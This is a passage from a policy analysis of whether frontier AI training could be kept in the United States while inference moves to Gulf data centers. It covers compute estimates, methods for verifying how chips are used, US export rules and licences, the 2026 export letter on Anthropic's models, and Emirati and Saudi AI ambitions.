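which one eight-chip server could finish in about two days. This is post-training, but hardly frontier training if the result is a model that knows the ministry's forms. A limit on the size of training runs would not catch it. The developer has its own reason to control it, since the customer could also use fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards.

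A host might want to train a small national model only to serve speakers of its own language. Training a model with 70 billion weights on two trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the 35,000-chip site could do in under seven hours. Grok 4 required about 760 times as much compute. Egan's rule would allow the small model because it is far from the frontier, but a strict inference-only rule would forbid it.

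**Training over several sites.** Seven sites with 5,000 chips each together have as many chips as the site in the example. With fast enough connections, they could train one model together while each looked too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this from a state that wanted to break a ban on large training runs, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. If the resulting model is at the frontier, this is frontier training however the chips are divided, and a rule like Egan's would have to count the chips at all the sites together.

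The SL5 draft requires large transfers between weight enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, which would hinder training across distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may make such training infeasible. They mention one speculative workaround, in which sites doing reinforcement learning exchange their updates by disk once a day. A host training its own model would not have to follow the standard.

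### How developers divide their computing

The division between training and inference also determines how much business could go abroad. Brookings cautions that reliable figures over time are hard to obtain, and cites three conflicting industry-wide estimates. The IEA wrote in 2026 that AI's energy consumption had "shifted decisively from training to inference". In December 2025 McKinsey projected that inference would not need more energy than training until 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the trend was unclear. They thought high demand for AI might lead laboratories to train larger models, which would offset the growth of inference.

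The newest figures from Anthropic, a leading developer, are evidence against the IEA's conclusion. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 computing spending was $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, so about 40 percent went to serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development, and estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. The two shares come from different kinds of source, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. But the share spent on serving customers does not appear to have grown, even though Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone, $11.6 billion, was more than twice its revenue for all of 2025.

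Both accounts could be correct. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and the other users may mostly run existing models. The accounts may also define inference differently. An energy analyst might count the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning as inference, while the company's accountants count them as research.

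The developers' own figures matter more to the proposal than the worldwide total. If only inference for customers could go abroad, Anthropic could have moved less than a third of its computing in early 2026. That is still a large market. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, and a third of that is about $3.3 billion.

A weaker rule might keep only the final training run in the United States. This run produces the released model and includes its post-training. Denain and Wu estimated how much three companies spent on final training runs.

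| Company | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research. The table measures spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher. A rule covering only final runs would still have let OpenAI move most of its research computing abroad. A thief or a host at the foreign site could then have learned which experiments worked, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor with that knowledge could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost.

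### Chips that the developer runs

If the developer controls the machines, it can use attestation to refuse its key to any program that includes code for changing weights, so that neither the local operator nor a customer can train the model. The SL5 draft puts training, fine-tuning and inference in the same weight enclaves, so the list of signed programs would have to keep them apart.

But the developer writes that list and can sign a training program as easily as a serving one. If the rule is meant to bind the developer, someone else has to approve the list or at least audit it. A US agency could require the developer to log every program that received a key abroad. The agency would need enough expertise to recognize a training program from its source code, and a way to confirm that the log was complete.

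Even a perfect list of approved programs would not stop the developer from using the site to generate training data, because the developer has an account and an approved serving program responds to any account holder. The program could count the tokens it produces, and an auditor could compare the total with the tokens customers paid for. A large gap would suggest internal use. This comparison would work best for a company that charges for every token, and poorly for one that gives most of its service away.

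### Chips that the host owns

Attestation cannot enforce anything on a machine whose owner doesn't need the key. If G42 served an American model on some of the 35,000 chips it may buy for itself, the developer could check those machines but not the others, unless a license, contract or treaty required G42 to allow checks on all of them.

Scher and Thiergart examine what such checks could achieve if a well-resourced state tried to evade them. They consider verification feasible with enough political will, but most of the technical methods need years of development. In the meantime, inspectors could do some of the verification by visiting the data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the design information of data centers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear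 facilities. The plans would show how the owner had connected the chips.

Cameras and plans do not reveal what the chips are computing. Staff might do so, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well. A large training run needs engineers who know what it is, although those who depend on the host for their jobs may be reluctant to talk to foreign inspectors.

#### Slower links

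Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which 128 chips would keep fast links to each other but have only a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link could carry text but not the updates that chips exchange in training. The method needs physical access and monitoring, but inspectors would not have to see any code.

If the outside link carried 1 megabit per second, an update as large as the 1.4-terabyte model from earlier would take about 130 days to send, compared with 28 seconds over a single 400-gigabit link. A group of 128 chips working alone would need about 25 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit would also hinder reinforcement learning that used the group to generate answers, because each new version of the weights would take about 130 days to arrive.

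The same group could still train the small national model in 76 days and fine-tune larger ones. Better training methods could also get around the limit. If developers compressed each update a hundredfold, sending one would take 31 hours, which might be fast enough for a program that exchanged updates only once every day or two. Scher and Thiergart list advances in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification.

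Slow links would also limit the host's ability to serve customers. At 50 tokens per second for each customer, 1 megabit per second is enough for about 625 customers at once, which is few for 128 chips. Raising the limit tenfold would allow 6,250 customers but cut the time for a full update to 13 days. Pictures and video would need far more bandwidth. Operators that use separate groups of machines to process questions and generate answers would have to reorganize, since those groups exchange a lot of data. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) calculates that the speed of processing long questions depends heavily on the links between chips, though it relies on a model of optical hardware not yet in service.

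Inspectors would have to watch more than one network. In the design *DualPath* describes, each server also has a separate connection to storage of up to 400 gigabits per second. A host that slowed the main network could send training updates through the storage connection.

#### Power readings and records of use

Training and serving may draw power in different patterns, which inspectors could measure without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work this way against a determined state, which could change its programs to make training look like serving. Temporary access to the host's code would help, because inspectors could learn what each kind of work looks like on those chips. Power readings would not reveal whether a model was generating answers for use as training data, since this is inference and should draw power like any other inference.

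The host could instead keep a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors would then try to show that too little unexplained time remained for a forbidden run. The 33-day run uses about 28 million chip-hours, or 9 percent of the site's 307 million a year. Inspectors who accounted for 90 percent of the year's chip time could not rule out the run, because it would fit in the remaining 10 percent.

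They would also have to test whether the register was true, for example by running some of the declared jobs again and comparing the results. If 9 percent of the jobs were false and all were the same size, the chance that a random sample of 50 would include at least one false job is

1 − 0.91⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The number of tests could be modest, but finding a place to run them is harder. Scher and Thiergart want a data center that both sides trust not to leak the details of the work, and they call this "a tall order". Repeating a serving job would also require the customers' prompts, which the enclaves are meant to hide.

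#### Rules in the hardware

The hardware proposed by Petrie and colleagues would avoid some of this by putting an extra processor in the AI chip's enclosure to inspect the data and instructions that pass to and from the chip. The processor could add up the computation used for a model, cap the size of a cluster or block a job above some threshold without a valid license. It could also report that a model had stayed below the limit without revealing anything else about it. Inference-only chips would be a cruder solution, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the technologies whose development has to start early.

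The table applies these methods to three of the cases, assuming that whoever owns the chips has accepted the checks.

| Method | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Small national model | Answers written for training at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved serving software | Prevents it | Prevents it | Allows it |
| Slow links between groups | Prevent it with ordinary methods | Allow it | Hinder it if the weights change often |
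| Power readings | Might reveal it | Might reveal it | Would not reveal it |
| Register of chip use | Reveals it if more than 91% complete | Reveals it if more than 99.9% complete | Reveals it only if the purpose of each job is known |
| Rules in the hardware | Could prevent it | Could prevent it if the threshold is low | Could not tell the purpose |

None of the methods reliably catches an American developer who breaks the rule. A ban on sending unreleased weights abroad would probably help more in that case than any measurement at the site, because enforcing it depends on records that the developer keeps in the United States.

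Hardware rules are in theory the most promising method for the host's own training, but they are also the least ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set the rules. G42 would not be restrained by rules it could change, so it would have to give Washington, or some body that both accept, authority over chips it had paid for. Any chips it received before agreeing to that would not be covered until it let someone open the servers and install an extra processor.

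## What US export rules and licences have required

Any authority the US government has over chips that G42 buys for itself comes mainly from export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need a license to be exported. If an export needs a license, BIS can refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on certain customers or a requirement to report where the chips are.

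No US rule, and no license whose terms are public, has limited a foreign data center to inference or expressly required it to keep weights in processor enclaves. The closest was a January 2025 rule that would have restricted training the most powerful models outside the United States and 18 allies, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply.

| Measure | Limit on training abroad | Protection of weights abroad | What became of it |
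|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide rule on chips and weights | Yes, for the most powerful models, outside 18 allied countries | Yes, in detail, but without naming enclaves | Not enforced since May 2025 |
| May 2025: preliminary agreement on chips for the Emirates | None reported | None reported | Partly carried out |
| November 2025: approvals for G42 and Humain | None published | Security and reporting terms, details unpublished | G42 no longer needs a license for now; Humain does |
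| June 2026: letter restricting Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | No | Only by stopping exports | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| July 2026: rule easing exports to the Emirates | No | No | In force |
| November 2026: San Francisco Declaration on technology security | None reported | None reported | Working groups to follow |

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule a week before it left office. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could buy chips up to a cap.

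The rule would also have required developers to get a licence before exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to any country. Companies based in the allied countries could have used an exemption if they met certain security terms. BIS would normally have refused licences for buyers based elsewhere.

Open models were exempt, and they also affected which closed models needed a license. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as archived by AGORA, did not control any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open one. If the rule had still applied in July 2026, Moonshot AI's release of K3 could have raised that threshold and freed some closed American models from control.

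#### The limit on training

Companies that wanted large numbers of chips could apply to become validated end users, which BIS approves in advance so that they don't need a license for each shipment. In return they had to follow a list of guidelines, one of which is the closest the US government has come to publishing an inference-only rule. A validated company could not train a controlled model, "in whole or in part", outside the United States and the 18 allies, but it could serve models there and rent out chips for inference. It also could not rent chips in any location to a company based outside those countries for training such a model, so a Gulf company could not have trained one on a validated company's cluster in Texas.

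The ban had a generous exception for fine-tuning, which could use up to 25 percent of the computing that went into the original model. For a model the size of Grok 4, that would be

0.25 × 6.4 × 10²⁶ = 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is more than the threshold for control. A site with 35,000 GB300 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed could do that much in about 53 days. The guidelines do not settle whether reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning. If it does, a developer could have done much of its post-training in Abu Dhabi. The guidelines also treated released and unreleased models alike, so the weights of the next model could have gone abroad for the purpose.

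#### The limits on quantity

An American company with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States. It could put no more than 25 percent outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-allied country. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed the 7 percent limit. But a company with a million chips could still have put 70,000 in the Emirates, twice as many as at the 35,000-chip site.

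Buyers without special approval shared a cap for their whole country. CSIS converts it into 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, through 2027. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would perform

49,901 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 59 days. The cap would have kept a Gulf state well behind the largest American companies, but it would not have stopped the state from reaching the threshold if it pooled its chips.

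The guidelines' ban on training applied only to validated companies. With validation, an Emirati company could have had far more chips, up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents in one country by the end of 2027, but would have had to accept the ban. Without it, the company would have had fewer chips but would not have been bound by the ban. US export law would still have covered any controlled weights it produced on American chips, so it would have needed a license to send them abroad or transfer them to someone else.

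#### The security terms

A site in the Emirates could hold controlled weights only if a company from the United States or an allied country owned or operated it. The guidelines called for round-the-clock patrols, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and allowed no windows in the server area. The operator needed procedures to prevent chips from being seized, and hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering. It also had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used.

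Each connection to the weights needed a speed limit that matched its legitimate purpose. If a thief could use a connection to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow interface that reviewers had checked. For the 1.4-terabyte model, six months works out at

1.4 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 89,000 bytes per second,

which is enough to answer only about 440 customers at once, at 200 bytes per second each. Nearly every commercial service would therefore have needed the narrow interface. It resembles the single channel that Pattern Labs and Anthropic later recommended for enclaves.

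The guidelines require companies to follow a National Security Agency guide and a long federal catalog of security controls. They do not mention processor enclaves, but a company might have chosen enclaves as one way to protect against tampering.

#### The end of enforcement

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. It promised a formal notice and, later, a replacement rule, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

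More than a year later, the regulations still required a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) acknowledges. BIS was enforcing this requirement only for certain groups of countries, and for companies based in Macau or in countries under arms embargoes. A later administration could perhaps enforce it everywhere without writing a new rule.

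### Chips for the Gulf, license by license

President Trump visited the Gulf just after the announcement. Under the preliminary agreement that followed, the Emirates would reportedly receive 500,000 chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. If those chips were as fast as the GB300, G42 could use one year's share to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days.

No reported term of the agreement limited such runs. Gulf officials expected the chips to let companies such as G42 and Humain train their own frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which criticises the policy.

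After the agreement, older rules still required a license for every chip sale to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. Each allotment was about a third of what G42 had wanted every year and more than twice the Diffusion Framework's ordinary cap for an entire country, which CSIS puts at about 13,200 GB300s.

The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Export licenses are normally confidential, and the department has not published these terms in full. The terms may have covered model weights or training, but nothing public shows that they did. Just Security mentions one kind of restriction on use, which limited China's remote access to Gulf data centers. BIS can evidently set conditions on who uses a chip after delivery, so it could probably set one on training too.

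Slow licensing may have limited G42 more than any written condition. By July 2026, the company had received only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size. Humain had received at least some chips in December 2025, though it had publicly spoken of 600,000 over three years. The US government withdrew a draft chip rule in March 2026 and still had no general replacement for the Diffusion Framework, so it decided on exports to the Gulf case by case.

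### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to the use of a finished model. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities. On June 9 it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against use for hacking. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access to it, including foreign nationals inside the United States, even its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut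 off both models for everyone.

Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

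#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets BIS require a license when a product might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

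It is harder to say whether using a model over the internet legally counts as an export at all, because the customer receives answers while the weights stay where they are. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access. As Mayer Brown points out, the bill suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

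The department withdrew the controls before the courts had much time to rule. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of approved organizations and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In a letter of June 30, the department withdrew the remaining controls on both models, 18 days after the first order (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

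Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). He did not concede that the department had lacked the power to restrict the models. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said they did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

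#### Effects at home and abroad

The letter restricted who could use or work on the models, regardless of where the chips were. A customer in Abu Dhabi needed a license to use Fable 5 whether it ran in Virginia or locally, so secure enclaves would not have removed the requirement. The same terms could also have disrupted training in the United States, because a foreign engineer in San Francisco could no longer work on the models without a license.

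The license requirement also covered transfers within a foreign country, so a company in Abu Dhabi could not lawfully pass its copy of the weights to another company there without a license. A developer with its key server in California could have complied by withholding the keys, but one that kept its keys in Abu Dhabi would have needed the local operator's help.

### The July 2026 rule for the Emirates

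On July 10, by contrast, BIS eased export controls for the Emirates by putting the country into Country Group A:5, a category of close partners that includes long-standing NATO allies. It cited the country's status as a major defense partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026)).

Country Group A:5 would normally have freed every buyer in the Emirates from the chip license that BIS was still enforcing. The rule instead keeps the license and exempts a list of buyers:

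- **Government agencies of the Emirates.** The exemption includes the armed forces but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42.** Unless BIS gives notice otherwise, their approval expires on April 6, 2027. They are supposed to become American companies by then, or apply again.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries.** These are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

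Anthropic is not on the list. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS expects the change to reduce license applications by about 50 a year.

The rule does not limit what approved buyers may train or set terms for protecting model weights. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If that happens, a G42 site could pass a test based on the operator's nationality without any change to its chips, location or workloads.

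#### What the critics say BIS gave up

Just Security argues that the United States gave up control over computing through the rule and got little visible in return. G42 can now buy millions of chips and host frontier models without the security conditions that applied to earlier shipments. The limits on Chinese remote access were in export licenses, so they disappear when no license applies. The US government also has less information and legal authority to protect weights in the Gulf.

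The critics are right about the mechanism. A license would be the obvious place for BIS to require G42 to serve models only, or to keep them in enclaves, and G42 does not currently need one. The article goes too far in extending this point to state-backed Emirati companies in general, because those not on the list still need licenses. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, likewise describes the rule's benefits as conditional, with a separate "carve-out" for advanced computing.

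BIS still has some influence over G42. It can let the approval lapse, and because each company's entry on the list defines what that company may receive, a future entry might include conditions. Licensing rules on military and intelligence uses still apply to every company on the list. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates and says it works closely with authorities there against smuggling.

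G42 has almost nine months between the rule and the approval's expiry in April 2027 to import chips without a license. If the approval lapsed, BIS could stop new shipments but would find it hard to impose new conditions on the chips already in Abu Dhabi. A threat to cut off supply would matter most to a company that still needed many more chips, as G42 probably would if it wanted to keep up with frontier AI.

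### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment, and the Saudi company Humain still needs a license for advanced chips. BIS could make the next license conditional on a limit on training or the use of attested enclaves. It therefore has more leverage over Humain than over G42, even though the November 2025 approvals gave both companies the same number of chips.

The difference may not last. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for similar terms, and doubts that Washington can keep favoring the Emirates over Saudi Arabia and Israel. If BIS gave Humain an exemption modeled on G42's, it would lose the same means of setting conditions in Saudi Arabia.

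### A declaration and a threatened tax

In November 2026 the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The nine were the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Saudi Arabia did not sign.

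The declaration's signatories plan to coordinate more closely on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a hostile account in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. One of those groups could work on protecting model weights, but no published account mentions a limit on training.

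Days later, on November 20, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not let companies build data centers in other countries. He then said that they could, but would face "a tremendous tax" (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*). He argued that China would otherwise take all the data centers. He gave no details of how the tax would work and said he had not yet told his officials about it (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

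Trump made no distinction between training and inference, so the tax could apply to a site that only served finished models. It would also apply to the American companies whose presence is supposed to make Gulf sites safer. G42 could still build its own data centers and equip them with American chips under the July rule.

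## What host states have asked for and built

Such a tax could help Gulf companies if it kept American rivals out of the region. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, thought that uncertain US policy might give the region's technology firms an edge. MEED (2026), by contrast, thought in *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* that the threat added risk to $153 billion of planned projects.

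Gulf states want to do more than host foreign models. The Emirates already has its own, which perform well for their size but were trained with far less computing power than frontier American models.

### The Emirates

G42 provides the computing. The Straits Times reported that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls the company. A developer that rents space from G42 is therefore in effect dealing with the state. G42 leads the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where the first gigawatt will cost $30 billion. Larry Ellison, chairman of Oracle, which is one of the American partners, said this first phase could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. He was describing a site for serving models, but Gulf officials had also hoped G42 would train frontier models.

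The most ambitious recent models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi. On September 3, 2026, MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. K2 Horizon is unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The university released the training data and code along with the weights, so others can inspect and repeat the work.

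The largest model uses only about 23.6 billion of its weights for each token, according to the technical report by the K2 Team (2026), *K2-Horizon*. The team trained it on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training. At six operations per weight and token, that comes to

6 × 2.36 × 10¹⁰ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training Grok 4 took more than 260 times as much compute as training K2. The 35,000 chips that the US government approved for G42 in 2025 could complete the K2 training run in about 19 hours at 40 percent of peak speed.

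In the team's own tests, the largest model came first or second among five open models on most programming and agent benchmarks. On one test of tool use, it also beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model. Its main weakness was expert-level science.

It is unclear whether the university trained K2 Horizon in the Emirates. The K2 Team describes the cluster's hardware, including its Nvidia H200 chips and network cards, but does not say which country it was in. The institute that built the models has offices in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley, and Middle East AI News reports that it opened in May 2025 with a facility in Sunnyvale, California. If a later K2 model reached the frontier, a rule based only on location would let the institute train it in Sunnyvale but not in Abu Dhabi.

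The institute's models have grown more than tenfold in a year by total weights. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a model with about 32 billion weights. K2 Think V2, a joint project with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras, had 70 billion in January 2026. Middle East AI News calls V2 "fully sovereign", which seems to refer to control of the data and methods, since the institute depends on American chips.

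The Technology Innovation Institute, another Abu Dhabi research center, has focused on language. In October 2026 it introduced a model for the Emirati dialect in the post *Falcon-Emirati* (2026). The model has seven billion weights, according to Aletihad's *"الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). It is also unclear where the institute trained the model, but one of that size needs little sovereign capacity. K2 Horizon's model of the same size would have taken about a month to train on 1,000 H200 chips.

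### Saudi Arabia and Britain

Saudi Arabia is relying on Humain, which plans more than $100 billion of investment and 2,200 megawatts of data centers, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?*. They list Arabic-language models among its projects but don't give sizes, dates or training locations. Just Security reports that Humain's executives gave few details about the buildout on a Saudi podcast in May 2026. Some government services reportedly use the company's first Blackwell chips, which suggests the chips run inference. The evidence for a Saudi training program is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the Emirati one.

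Egan would accept Britain as a partner at the frontier and allow frontier training there, even though Britain is not buying enough computing for it. A group of British companies is building a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. This model is clearly home-trained, but Isambard-AI draws only about five megawatts. The first part of the Abu Dhabi cluster, due to open in 2026, is 40 times as large. The United Arab Emirates may therefore soon have enough computing for frontier training, but Egan's rule would forbid it there.

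### Why hosts want to train

Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, argued for control when he launched K2 Horizon. He said progress depends on being able to examine and improve the technology, "not simply access it through an API", the interface through which developers sell use of their models. He praised the Emirates for deciding to build AI instead of waiting for it. An American model in an enclave would not satisfy him even if it ran in Abu Dhabi, because the enclave would keep local researchers from examining the weights.

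Engineers also learn skills from training a model that they would not learn from running a finished one. During K2 Horizon's largest pretraining run, the team had to return to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, often because the model's error rate had suddenly jumped. Engineers learn to handle such failures by running large training jobs. The Emirates particularly needs this experience because, by one estimate cited in Just Security, only about 15 percent of its AI talent studied there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. People who came for a job can leave for another one, especially during a war. But a university can teach these skills on a cluster much smaller than those used to train frontier models.

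Language is an even weaker reason to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state can adapt an open model to its own language for less than $10 million. India has taken a similarly modest approach by supporting Sarvam, whose models for Indian languages are used in health and education.

Income is a reason to host data centers, regardless of what the chips are used for. The Emirates wants to depend less on oil, and it may gain customers because of American opposition to data centers. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and describes both Gulf states as competing for the computing that Silicon Valley might move abroad. They could earn that income by serving American models, whereas K2 Horizon is free to download.

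The fear of being cut off is harder to address. When Anthropic shut off Mythos and Fable in June 2026, companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them too. Most had no contractual remedy, because Anthropic was obeying a government order. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. MBZUAI's launch statement, two months after the models returned, did not mention the shutdown, though Xing's complaint about APIs fits it well.

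Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The comparison explains well why states want their own AI models, but it is a weaker argument for building them, because a model soon falls behind and its owner must train another, while a navigation system keeps working for years after launch.

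Training at home would give the Emirates only partial independence. Washington could not switch off a model whose weights were already in Abu Dhabi, but it could withhold the chips for the next one. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, pointed out during Nvidia's troubles in November that the Gulf's dependence on a single American supplier also carries commercial risk. A state that only wants a model nobody can withdraw could download an open-weight model.

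### Reasons to settle for inference

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can control inference but cannot train frontier models. A government could run capable open or licensed models for its own agencies and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data center costs nearly $40 billion. The frontier models of late 2027 may cost $1 billion to $3 billion each to train, and a state would soon have to pay again to stay at the frontier.

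About every eight months, better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance. A determined state can therefore always build a model as good as those from a year earlier, but its rivals will be using better ones by then.

The cost argument is convincing for a country starting with little, but less so for the UAE, which has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Shortages of chips and experienced staff are more serious obstacles there than money. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that no state other than the United States and China is credibly on its way to independent frontier capability. The scale of K2 Horizon supports that judgment, but the model also shows that an Emirati institution can organize every stage of training.

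Some Gulf officials seem to have become less ambitious about AI. Just Security reports that Saudi officials were emphasizing applications over new models even before the war. The Emirati minister for AI presented his country's expansion as measured rather than "blindly" building ahead of demand. Recent deals also focus on applications. Saudi Aramco is working with IBM on industrial AI, and G42 is working with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools.

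This shift may reflect what the Gulf states could get more than what they wanted. Just Security suggests that difficulty in obtaining advanced AI helped cause it, and Washington eased G42's access to chips only in July, two months before K2 Horizon came out. If G42 now buys far more chips and still concentrates on banking software, that will be better evidence that it has given up on frontier AI.

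### The strikes and the revised campus

The war with Iran began in February 2026. On March 1, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports that the attacks damaged the buildings and cut power, and that water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again. The company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

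Iran also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. In April its armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show the site. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

By September, Emirati officials were planning to spread most of the campus across the country, according to four of Reuters' sources. The first gigawatt would stay where it was, with more protection against air attack. Officials were considering building some sites underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also included missile and drone interceptors and electronic jamming.

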